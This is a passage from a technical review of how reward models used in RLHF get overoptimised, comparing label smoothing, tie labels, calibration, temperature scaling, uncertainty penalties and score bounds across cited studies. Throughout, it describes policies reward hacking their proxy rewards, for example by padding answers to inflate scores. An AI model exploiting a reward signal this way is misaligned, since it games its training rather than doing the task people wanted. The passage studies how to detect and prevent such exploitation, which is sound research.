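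This outcome depends on the two rates. Zhu and colleagues prove that the equations they use to analyse the method have only one resting point, where all scores are equal and every label is one half. Under these equations, a model trained for long enough loses everything it has learned. But the equations assume that all comparisons of a pair share one label. When each comparison keeps its own label, as in the bandit calculation above, training can settle at any scores whose predictions match the labels. In either case, a poor choice of rates or stopping time can leave errors in place or remove real preferences.

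Zhu and colleagues first tested iterative data smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. They compared it with the ordinary loss and with a pessimistic method that lowers the scores of rarely compared arms. Both overfitted and led to overoptimisation. With iterative data smoothing, the policy approached the best possible reward as its KL divergence grew. They ran a single random seed because the curves depend heavily on which comparisons occur.

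The same happened with neural reward models. Gold reward eventually fell under the ordinary models but kept rising under the smoothed ones. Those runs used dialogue data and a Pythia policy with only 125 million parameters. Smoothing also did better in a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models in that experiment had similar held-out loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies had substantially different gold rewards.

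This experiment is the closest of those on soft labels to a direct test of exploitability in reinforcement learning, but the policy was very small, and Zhu and colleagues do not state how many runs each curve represents. They also used the same KL coefficient, 0.001, for every reward model and described the decline in terms of training steps. If smoothing reduced the score gaps, the same coefficient would have kept the policy closer to its starting point, so part of the apparent robustness could come from the policy changing more slowly.

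### Ties as a target of one half

A tie is the extreme case of a soft label, with a target probability of 0.5 for each response. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, and training pushes them together whenever they differ. At a gap of 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.45, close to its limit of 0.5.

Tie labels predate language-model reward models. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots from preferences between short clips of behaviour, using a program in place of a human teacher. One version of this teacher labelled two clips as equal when their true rewards were almost the same. On the difficult task of making a four-legged robot walk, it led to better results than a teacher that always picked the clip with the higher reward. Wrong labels often caused poor performance.

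*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses ties to prevent reward hacking in video generation. Annotators mark each video as a pass or a fail, for instance on whether bodies look deformed. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these judgements, but on only 55% of direct comparisons between videos. The researchers then pair passing videos with failing ones, with a target of 1 for the pass. They also pair passing videos with each other as ties, with a target of 0.5. They leave out pairs of failing videos because one may be much worse than the other.

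They argue that ordinary training only requires every passing video to score above every failing one, so a passing video with some irrelevant feature can score far higher than other passing videos. A policy will then pursue that feature. Tie labels penalise these gaps, and the trained reward model did give passing videos more similar scores.

Lian and colleagues used the reward models to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with a version of GRPO. They measured the results with two automatic metrics, one for how realistic people look and one for motion quality.

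| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary loss | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The reward models had nearly the same accuracy, but the one trained with ties more than doubled the improvement in human fidelity. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would have made no difference, but training with ties changes the relative sizes of the gaps. If a group of four videos scores 0, 0, 4 and 8, the advantages of the last two are 0.30 and 1.51. Lowering the top score to 5 changes them to 0.77 and 1.21, so the policy learns more from the third video and less from the top one.

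The same division could weaken the effect later in training. Once nearly all the videos in a group pass, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies any differences the ties did not remove. The experiment also compares only endpoints, so it does not show where overoptimisation would begin.

Another of Lian and colleagues' experiments suggests that compressed scores are not good in themselves. They added a penalty that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.3% against 78.5% without the penalty, but the average gap between passing and failing videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97. The generator trained with this reward model was worse on both metrics, with human fidelity at 0.883 and motion quality at 0.115. They blame the smaller gap, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel a uniform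 reduction of 20%. The penalty more likely did harm by changing the relative gaps, for example by erasing useful distinctions between videos of the same class.

### Wrong labels or rare responses

Label smoothing could make a reward model harder to exploit by reducing the damage from wrong labels, or by keeping scores low for responses unlike almost anything in the training data.

Wrong labels are common in some datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit. The highest figures probably include many close calls as well as actual mistakes. Pan and colleagues stress that error rates vary with the difficulty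 of the example, which a single ε does not account for.

Kim and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on wrong labels. MMPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.13 points on UltraFeedback but by 0.74 on SHP, where Pan and colleagues' tool flagged far more labels. Simply discarding SHP pairs with small vote differences gave most of the benefit, raising the grade from 6.49 to as much as 7.08, compared with 7.23 for MMPO. On UltraFeedback, discarding close pairs made the policy worse.

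However, the arithmetic gives less support to this explanation for uniform smoothing. When a model correctly ranks a mislabelled pair by 5 points, the ordinary loss pushes towards the wrong label with a strength of 0.993, and smoothing with ε = 0.05 only reduces this to 0.943. Smoothing barely weakens the effect of a wrong label until the model has begun to fit it. The result from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also suggests a different explanation, since soft labels helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where GPT-4 almost always agreed with the original label. The benefit on those pairs probably came from preventing the model from relying on a few easy features.

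An experiment with artificial label errors could separate the explanations. Researchers could label pairs with a gold model and flip a quarter of the labels at random, so they would know which ones were wrong. They could then train four reward models, applying smoothing to only the flipped pairs, only the correct pairs, all pairs, or none. Tolerance of wrong labels would be the main cause if smoothing only the flipped pairs produced most of the improvement in gold reward at equal n or equal KL divergence, but not if smoothing only the correct pairs did.

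A further test with no flipped labels would target rare responses. The researchers could add a harmless feature, such as a legal disclaimer, to a known number of winning responses and check whether smoothing makes optimised policies use it less. Coste and colleagues found that overoptimisation is hard to detect with clean labels, so the test would need heavy optimisation.

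## Calibration and temperature scaling

Label smoothing changes the score gaps that a reward model learns. A developer can instead correct the gaps after training, so that the preference probabilities they imply match how often annotators agree. Fitting a single number can repair badly miscalibrated probabilities, but whether this makes the reward model harder to exploit depends on the kind of correction.

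### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose the higher-scoring response. For example, among pairs where it predicts a 75% preference, annotators should choose that response 75% of the time. To check this, a developer groups held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs where annotators chose the higher-scoring response. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the predictions, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the predicted and observed values, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

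| Pairs | Average predicted preference | Annotators who agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% | 52% | 0.03 |
| 400 | 75% | 65% | 0.10 |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.094, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, warn against the easy mistake of binning pairs by the predicted probability of the response that won. Every outcome in every bin is then a win, so a model gets an ECE of zero only if it always gives the winning response a probability of 1. They instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, with an outcome of 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Binning by the higher-scoring response, as in the table, gives the same overall ECE.

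A reward model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. As Shen and colleagues note, a model that always predicts the average outcome has an ECE of zero. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is 50%, so a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated.

ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that is nearly certain about every pair has an ECE close to its error rate, so making fewer errors lowers its ECE even if its confidence stays the same. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7% for a baseline with 69.6% accuracy on RewardBench, and 5.2% for its best model, which had 90.9% accuracy, although it measured calibration on three quality tiers rather than on pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) also found that more accurate models tended to have lower ECE on RewardBench 2, but the correlation was imperfect.

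### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, so the predicted preference becomes σ((r_w − r_l)/T). Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Compute the score gaps on comparisons that the reward model did not train on.
2. Find the T that minimises the average of −log σ((r_w − r_l)/T) over those comparisons.
3. Divide all scores by that T.

For any prediction with two outcomes, temperature scaling replaces a probability s with σ(log(s/(1 − s))/T), the form given in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the score gap.

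If all the pairs in each bin of the example have the same gap, the best T is 2.04. The predictions become 52.5%, 63.1% and 80.9%, and the ECE falls from 0.094 to 0.011. The ECE does not reach zero because a single value of T cannot correct all three bins exactly.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases as the gap grows. The developer sorts the pairs by gap. Wherever a group has a lower rate of agreement than the group with the next smaller gap, the developer merges the two and gives both their average rate, repeating until the rates never fall. For example, three equally sized groups with rates of 60%, 70% and 66% become 60%, 68% and 68%. The rates in the table above already rise, so isotonic regression would reproduce them and the ECE would be zero on the fitting data. But with few pairs it also reproduces noise, so the developer should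 measure ECE on fresh comparisons.

Isotonic regression applied to score gaps produces probabilities but not scores, because the corrected gaps, like those with a margin term, may not add up across pairs. To use it for policy training, a developer has to fit it to the scores of individual responses.

### Lower ECE, same policy

In the example, dividing the scores by 2.04 removes almost 90% of the ECE. Because this only rescales the scores, it doesn't change which responses best-of-n selects or the curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

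Shen and colleagues show that ECE can improve when the training data get worse. They trained reward models on four preference datasets and randomly flipped a growing share of the labels. With UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the ECE on RewardBench pairs from 0.183 to 0.086. Accuracy on RewardBench held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. On UltraFeedback's validation set, models trained with 30% flipped labels kept 93–95% of their peak accuracy, although a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%.

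As the noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from the loss. On average, flipping 30% of the labels has the same effect on the loss as label smoothing with ε = 0.3. For a unanimous preference, the score gap that minimises the loss falls from infinity to 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 70%. The original model was overconfident on the benchmark, so shrinking its score gaps brought its predicted probabilities closer to its accuracy. Temperature scaling could have achieved much of this improvement without corrupting any labels.

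Label noise does not seem to make reward models harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation easier to see with noisy labels than with clean ones. They did not measure ECE, and the study that did used different models and did not measure overoptimisation. Together, the two studies suggest that label noise can lower ECE and make overoptimisation worse.

### A form of calibration that would be enough

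A stricter kind of calibration would rule out overoptimisation. It requires that, for every prompt, the reference policy's responses with a given score have an average gold reward equal to that score. Best-of-n selects responses by score alone, and the exact KL-regularised optimum reweights them by score alone, so neither changes the average gold reward among responses with the same score. With both methods, expected gold reward therefore equals expected proxy score, which never falls as n grows or β shrinks.

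Isotonic regression can produce such scores if the developer fits it to gold rewards separately for each prompt. In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gave the responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the proxy scores were 0, 1 and 2, and the gold rewards were 0, 1 and −2. The third response has a higher proxy score than the second but a lower gold reward, so isotonic regression gives both responses their probability-weighted average gold reward, (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.10 = 0.7. The new scores are 0, 0.7 and 0.7.

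At a KL divergence of 0.124, the expected gold reward is now 0.194 instead of 0.079. With further optimisation it rises towards 0.7, whereas with the original scores it eventually turned negative. Best-of-n also improves if it breaks ties at random, because the tie keeps it from always favouring the worst response.

Labels are hard to get because the harmful response appears only once in a hundred samples, and someone has to judge it for each prompt. The relevant responses are even rarer under heavier optimisation. At n = 1,000, the selected response typically comes from the top 0.1% of samples. If predictions for that 0.1% were wrong by 0.8 and all the others were perfect, the ECE would be only 0.0008. A normal test set also pools many prompts, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others.

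The guarantee is exact for best-of-n and for the theoretical optimum, but only approximate for PPO, because PPO trains a neural network, which cannot reweight responses by score alone. Raising the probability of one response also raises that of others with similar features.

### Temperatures that vary by prompt

Developers normally use one β for all prompts. If the reward model is more overconfident on some prompts than on others, correcting each with its own temperature changes how the policy's KL divergence is distributed across prompts.

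Suppose the scores for each of two prompts follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, with standard deviation 1 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B. Each extra point of score adds, on average, one point of gold reward on A but only a quarter of a point on B. If the scores have standard deviation s, the optimal policy raises the average score by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). Dividing prompt B's scores by 4 makes a point of score worth the same gold reward on both prompts. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 then keeps the average KL divergence across the two prompts the same.

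| | Gold gain on A | KL on A | Gold gain on B | KL on B | Average gain | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B's scores divided by 4, β = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The average gain in gold reward rises by 25% at the same average divergence. Best-of-n does not improve, because the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same.

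Fitting a separate temperature for each prompt requires many labels per prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a different kind of calibration. It replaces each response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. This takes extra samples but no extra labels. It gives every prompt a similar spread of scores, even when the original differences in spread were justified.

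In the three-response example, the scores become 0.45, 0.945 and 0.995, which nearly closes the gap between the good response and the bad one. At a divergence of 0.124, the gold reward is 0.184, more than double the original 0.079. If the rare response had been the best, with a gold reward of 2, the same change would have lowered the result only slightly, from 0.322 to 0.308. Balashankar and colleagues report that this step reduced reward hacking and raised the win rate over the starting model on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to a judge separate from the reward model.

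### Calibration after the policy has moved

Calibration describes an average over a particular set of responses, and optimisation changes that set. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% preference for the higher-scoring response in each of a group of test pairs. In 99% of the pairs, that response is sound and wins 90.8% of the time. In the other 1%, it scores higher because of padding and wins only 10% of the time. The average win rate is 90%, so the model looks calibrated. If a policy then learns to pad its answers until padding explains the higher score in half of the pairs with a 90% prediction, the higher-scoring response wins only 50.4% of the time, while the unchanged reward model still predicts 90%.

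*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study of RLHF, reported that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated on held-out data, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. In an experiment that showed the limits of good calibration, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed at first but diverged as they rose, with the model used for training giving the higher scores.

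One remedy is to refit the temperature on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. In the padding example, agreement at that gap has dropped to about 50%, so the fitted T would become very large. This would shrink the score differences and raise the effective β, which would keep the policy closer to the reference model. Refitting T cannot separate padded answers from sound ones, however. Retraining the reward model on the same comparisons could, because it can change the ranking.

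Process reward models have an additional problem. They score unfinished solutions, usually to maths problems, by estimating the probability that the language model will go on to reach the right answer. That probability depends on which language model continues the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

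r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂),

where r is the predicted probability, q₁ the true probability for the policy that generated the training labels and q₂ the true probability for the policy now in use. Even a perfect model of the old policy has an error of q₁ − q₂.

To show this, they had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finish partial solutions. The reward model overestimated the weaker model's chances of success on familiar geometry problems, and did so even more on an unfamiliar benchmark. Reward models that score finished answers don't make the error caused by switching to a weaker model, since the quality of a finished answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it. They face only the error caused by unfamiliar data, which grows when the policy produces unfamiliar responses.

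Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found similar overestimation, strongest for weak models and hard problems, and judged temperature scaling inadequate to correct it. They retrained the output layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10% quantile, which gives a cautious estimate. They wanted calibrated scores to decide how many samples to draw, rather than to rank answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct answer with probability C takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts. For C = 99%, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. If the reward model's estimate is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, sampling would stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance that any of them is correct.

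### Lowering uncertain scores

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, so it doesn't change how responses rank. A Bayesian reward model also estimates how uncertain each score is, which lets a developer subtract more from the scores with the least support in the training data. This can change the ranking, and therefore which response best-of-n selects.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested penalizing uncertain reward scores, using a 70-million-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After ordinary training, they approximated the range of weights that would fit the comparisons about equally well and computed how much each score varied across that range. They then subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from the score, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

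They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with up to 12,500 samples each. Gold reward under the ordinary proxy eventually fell, while both penalties improved results considerably. Subtracting the variance perhaps worked slightly better than the other penalty. An ensemble of reward models also clearly beat the single ordinary model.

A standard deviation penalty and a variance penalty behave differently when a policy exaggerates one feature. Suppose the score is w·f, where f is the amount of the feature and w is a learned weight with standard error s. Subtracting k standard deviations leaves (w − ks)f, which still rises without limit if w is larger than ks. Subtracting k times the variance leaves wf − ks²f², which peaks at f = w/(2ks²). With w = 1, s = 0.1 and k = 1, the peak is at f = 50. If the training responses had values of f up to 5, a policy could still raise its penalized score by increasing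 f to ten times that amount.

Uncertainty penalties are therefore weakest against consistent bias. Thousands of comparisons that favour long answers make the reward model confident that length is good, so s is small and the penalty barely applies. Penalties work better against rare errors. In the three-armed bandit, the gap based on a single comparison has a standard error of at least 2, while the gap based on a thousand has one of 0.07. Subtracting one standard error can put the worthless arm back behind the best one, but like early stopping, it also holds back good arms that are rarely compared. Penalties can fail even against rare errors, since the pessimistic method in Zhu and colleagues' bandit experiments still led to overoptimisation.

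*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian output layer. All had similar calibration, with an ECE below 0.1, and none was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The study left out policy training so that it could evaluate the estimates separately from effects specific to PPO and DPO.

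In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) go further and rebuild the score as a sum of a few non-negative factors, with uncertainty about both the factors and their weights. They report substantially less overoptimisation, but their method also discourages the model from relying on many features at once, so the improvement may not come from better uncertainty estimates.

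### Calibration and policy training in the same study

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) measured both calibration and the performance of trained policies. Its reward models read a coding agent's whole attempt to fix a software issue and estimate the probability that it succeeded, which can be checked by running tests on the code. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. However, one had about a third of the other's ECE. In reinforcement learning, this version produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

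A later experiment found large differences on other coding benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final SWE-RM model | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The models in both comparisons differed in more than calibration. The better of the two early models was also 9.5 percentage points more likely to score a successful attempt above a failed one, and the two had trained on different mixtures of data. In the later experiment, the poorly calibrated model had trained on 5,000 examples and SWE-RM on about 100,000. More ranking errors could explain the worse policies in both cases, and none of these studies varies calibration while holding the ranking fixed.

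Other results from Shum and colleagues show that calibration can worsen sharply with little effect on best-of-n selection. When they changed the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, the ECE on one agent's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541, but the success rate when choosing the best of 32 attempts fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%. A likely reason is that making successes 16 times rarer relative to failures lowers the log-odds of every prediction by about 2.8 (log 16), which worsens calibration without changing how the attempts rank.

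Some of the reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples showed overoptimisation under best-of-n, choosing worse attempts as the number of samples grew. Models trained on so little data were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.481 for 500 examples, about seven times the figure for 100,000. But poor calibration alone cannot make best-of-n worse, so too little data must have damaged the ranking as well.

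Calibration alone does not guarantee that policy updates are correct on average, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. A reward model that assigns every attempt the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its expected update is zero, even when the policy could still improve a lot.

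## Penalties and bounds on scores during reward-model training

Temperature scaling changes the size of the scores after training. Developers can also constrain scores during training by adding a penalty to the loss or building a limit into the network. Most of these methods keep scores near zero in some sense, but several control only the average score, so the gaps between scores can still become extreme.

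### What each device constrains

The ordinary loss on a pair with a single label widens the gap between the two scores without limit and does not determine their average. The table shows where the same pair's scores end up under six alternatives if training continues until the loss stops falling.

| Device | Formula | Average of the two scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pair centring | Adds η(r_w + r_l)² to the loss | Zero | No limit |
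| Squared batch mean | Adds λ(mean score in the batch)² to the loss | Any value, if other pairs balance it | No limit |
| Hinge loss | max(0, m − (r_w − r_l)) | Any value | Stops growing at m |
| Norm-normalised gap | −log σ((r_w − r_l) / √(r_w² + r_l²)) | Zero | Any positive size |
| tanh output | r = tanh(s), where s is the network's raw output | Zero | Approaches 2 |
| Logarithmic barrier | Adds −λ(log(5 + r) + log(5 − r)) for each score | Zero | Finite, with both scores between −5 and 5 |

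The hinge loss limits the score gap but discards the strength of the preference. The average loss is lowest when response A leads by the margin m, whether 55% or 99% of annotators prefer A. A KL-regularised policy would then respond to a narrow majority as strongly as to near-unanimity.

Dividing the gap by the norm of the two scores makes the loss depend on the scores' offset but not their scale, which is the reverse of the Bradley–Terry loss. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 20 and 10, because the normalised gap is 0.447 in both cases, but adding 100 to both 2 and 1 reduces the normalised gap to 0.007. The normalised gap also cannot exceed √2, so the predicted preference never rises above about 80%, however clear the difference between the responses.

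A tanh output keeps every score between −1 and 1. The gap between two scores then stays below 2, and the predicted preference below about 88%, unless the developer multiplies the output by a constant. Unlike a penalty, this bound also holds for new responses that a policy produces later. But it applies to the network's output, which may not be the score of a whole response. In the simulated-robot experiments of Lee and colleagues, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. If tanh bounded each step's reward, the scores of two 50-step clips could still differ by up to 100.

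### Centring fixes offsets but not gaps

Per-pair centring is useful for combining reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of five reward models and took, for example, the median or minimum of their scores. Since the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the level of the scores, one model might score two responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 11 and 12. The minimum scores are then 1 and 0, so the model with the higher level has no influence, even though it ranks the responses the other way round. Adding η(r_w + r_l)² with a small η gives the models a common level. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would reward off-centre scores, so the sign must be a slip.)

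This penalty does not limit the gap between the two scores. If the scores are a + g/2 and a − g/2, where a is their average and g is the gap, their sum is 2a and the penalty is 4ηa², which does not depend on g. Scores of 50 and −50 incur no penalty, while scores of 3 and 2 incur a penalty of 25η.

There is an exception when each response appears in several pairs. If a developer trains on every pair among K responses to one prompt, the penalties add up to

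η[(K − 2) Σr² + (Σr)²].

With two responses, the penalty contains only the squared sum of the scores. With four, it also contains 2Σr², which does shrink the scores. For example, scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 sum to zero but still incur a penalty of 40η.

Penalising the squared batch mean constrains scores less than per-pair centring does, because a pair with a high average can cancel out a pair with a low one. For randomly drawn batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is λ(μ² + v/B), where μ is the overall mean score and v is the variance of the pair averages. Like per-pair centring, this penalty doesn't depend on the gap between the two scores in a pair. At a batch size of 128, it constrains the averages of individual pairs only very weakly.

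Centring can still affect gaps indirectly, because a neural network uses the same weights for every response. If the score includes a positive weight on length, pairs of long answers have higher average scores than pairs of short ones. The per-pair penalty then reduces that weight, and with it the bias toward long answers, unless the network learns a separate offset for each prompt.

A developer can combine per-pair centring with label smoothing to fix the level of scores and limit the gaps between them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with a centring weight of 0.001.

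### The barrier in InternLM2

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a family of openly available language models, describes a reward model trained with a logarithmic barrier at −5 and 5. The barrier term has a weight of 0.02 and pushes a score x towards zero with a strength of 0.02 × 2x/(25 − x²). This strength is 0.002 at a score of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.198 at 4.9, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 5.

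The ranking part of the loss also limits gaps. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))², where P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. At P = 90%, this factor is 0.04, so pairs that the model already ranks with confidence have little effect on training. If the barrier applies to both scores of a pair with one label, the loss is lowest at scores of about 1.4 and −1.4, a gap of 2.8. With the ordinary ranking loss and the same barrier, the gap would be 5.2. In both cases, the scores that minimize the loss for a single pair are well inside the permitted range.

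The team said it added the barrier for convenience, so that different reward models would produce similar score ranges and it would not have to retune PPO for each one. Similar ranges mattered more than usual because the team did not normalise advantages, so the raw size of the scores directly affected training. But reward models with the same range can still differ in scale. Two could both stay between −5 and 5 while one's scores varied four times as much as the other's on a typical prompt, so the team's KL coefficient of 0.01 could still restrain their policies very differently.

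The InternLM2 team handled reward hacking separately from the barrier. After each of three rounds of PPO, it looked for new hacking patterns, built preference pairs from early and late policy responses that showed them, and added the pairs to the reward model's training data. It reports that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to suppress a pattern significantly. These pairs can correct the ranking where the policy has found an error, which the barrier can't do because it contains no information about which responses are bad. The barrier also acts only on responses in the training data, so a policy's new responses can still score above 5.

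Liu and colleagues compared eight losses for the Skywork reward model, including one called "focal loss with penalty". Its formula matches the ranking part of InternLM2's loss but has no barrier on the scores, so the comparison does not test the barrier.

### Growth in the hidden states

The most extensive study of a score penalty is by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They start by splitting a score into three factors:

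r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where W is the vector of weights in the final layer (the head), h the hidden state that represents the prompt and response, and ψ the angle between them. The score gap has the same form, with the difference h_w − h_l in place of h. Training can therefore widen a gap by lengthening the head, by moving the two hidden states apart or by turning their difference towards the head.

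In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the head's length stayed near its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of winners and losers grew throughout training, as did the variance of that distance, with a long tail of very large distances. They conclude that excessive variation in the length of hidden states is the main source of overoptimisation.

They attribute the head's stability to its gradient, which is small at first because the hidden states start close together, and small later because the score gap has grown. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too low for the head to change much. One pass through their 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and under the Adam optimiser each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A head weight could therefore move by about 0.002 per pass, whereas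 a typical weight in a head with 2,048 entries starts at around 0.02, so the head's norm could change by less than a tenth.

When only the head trains, as in Soudry and colleagues' theory and a proof in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), score gaps can grow without limit as the head's weights grow. A penalty on hidden states alone could therefore fail if the head is free to grow.

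### A loss and a gradient that disagree

Hong and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds the square of the batch's mean score to the ordinary loss. In the lay summary of *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, they write that balancing a batch's scores around zero "prevents extreme scoring". Their formal argument for this relies on a gradient that doesn't follow from the loss as printed.

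For a batch of B pairs, the penalty is the square of the sum of all 2B scores divided by 2B. Differentiating it with respect to any one score gives

(mean score in the batch) / B,

which is the same for every response. The paper instead gives r/B, where r is the response's own score. That is the derivative of a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores divided over the same 2B responses.

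For example, a batch might contain one pair with scores of 10 and −2 and another with scores of 1 and −1. The mean is 2, so the squared-batch-mean penalty pushes all four scores down equally strongly, including the two that are already negative. The printed gradient would instead push the score of 10 down ten times as strongly as the score of 1, and would raise the negative scores towards zero. If the −2 were −10, the batch mean would be zero and the penalty would have no effect on either extreme score, but the printed gradient would still move both towards zero.

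Penalising squared scores would limit the gap g between the two scores in a pair. For a pair with one label, the loss would be lowest where σ(−g) = λg/2, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The gap would then be 7.8 at λ = 0.0001, 5.8 at λ = 0.001 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01, the three weights that Hong and colleagues tried with their largest reward model. For a pair on which 75% of annotators agree, a penalty with λ = 0.01 would only lower the gap that minimises the loss from 1.10 to 1.07.

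The experiments below may therefore have used either of two different penalties. Substantial effects would be easier to explain if the code penalised the square of each score, although a penalty on the batch mean could also affect the ranking through shared weights. The code and models are public, so anyone reusing the method can check which penalty it applies.

### Four tests on unseen data

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Hong and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean that a reward model's accuracy keeps rising on familiar data while stagnating or falling on unfamiliar data. This definition does not involve a policy, so their first experiment measures generalisation rather than exploitability.

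The gold standard was ArmoRM, an openly available reward model. It labelled pairs of UltraFeedback responses, which 17 language models had written, and the researchers trained reward models on these labels with four random seeds each. They then tested the reward models' agreement with ArmoRM in four settings: familiar prompts and response models, new prompts only, new response models only, and new prompts with new response models. The new response models were four language models whose responses were not in the training set.

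The experiments compared the ordinary loss and BSR with the hinge loss, the norm-normalised loss and a loss designed to widen gaps. The gap-widening loss adds −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l) to the ordinary loss, which pushes every winner's score above zero and every loser's below it. When the winner scores 2.5 and the loser −2.5, the push on each score is about 12 times as strong as under the ordinary loss. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and a τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs.

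| Loss | Familiar data (accuracy, %) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| BSR | 85.4 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Hinge | 84.9 | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Norm-normalised | 82.7 | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Gap-widening | 84.5 | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |

Reward models trained with any of the losses did worse on responses from unfamiliar language models, and the choice of loss mattered much less than the change of data. BSR's advantage with new prompts and new response models amounts to ordering about 1.2% more pairs correctly. The gain was similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, smaller for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and almost zero for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where τ rose from 0.5566 to 0.5573.

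The gap-widening loss did worse than the ordinary loss in all 16 comparisons across these four reward models. This supports the view that inflated gaps harm generalisation, but the loss also imposes the dubious requirement that the losing response score below zero even when both responses are good, and that the winning response score above zero even when both are bad.

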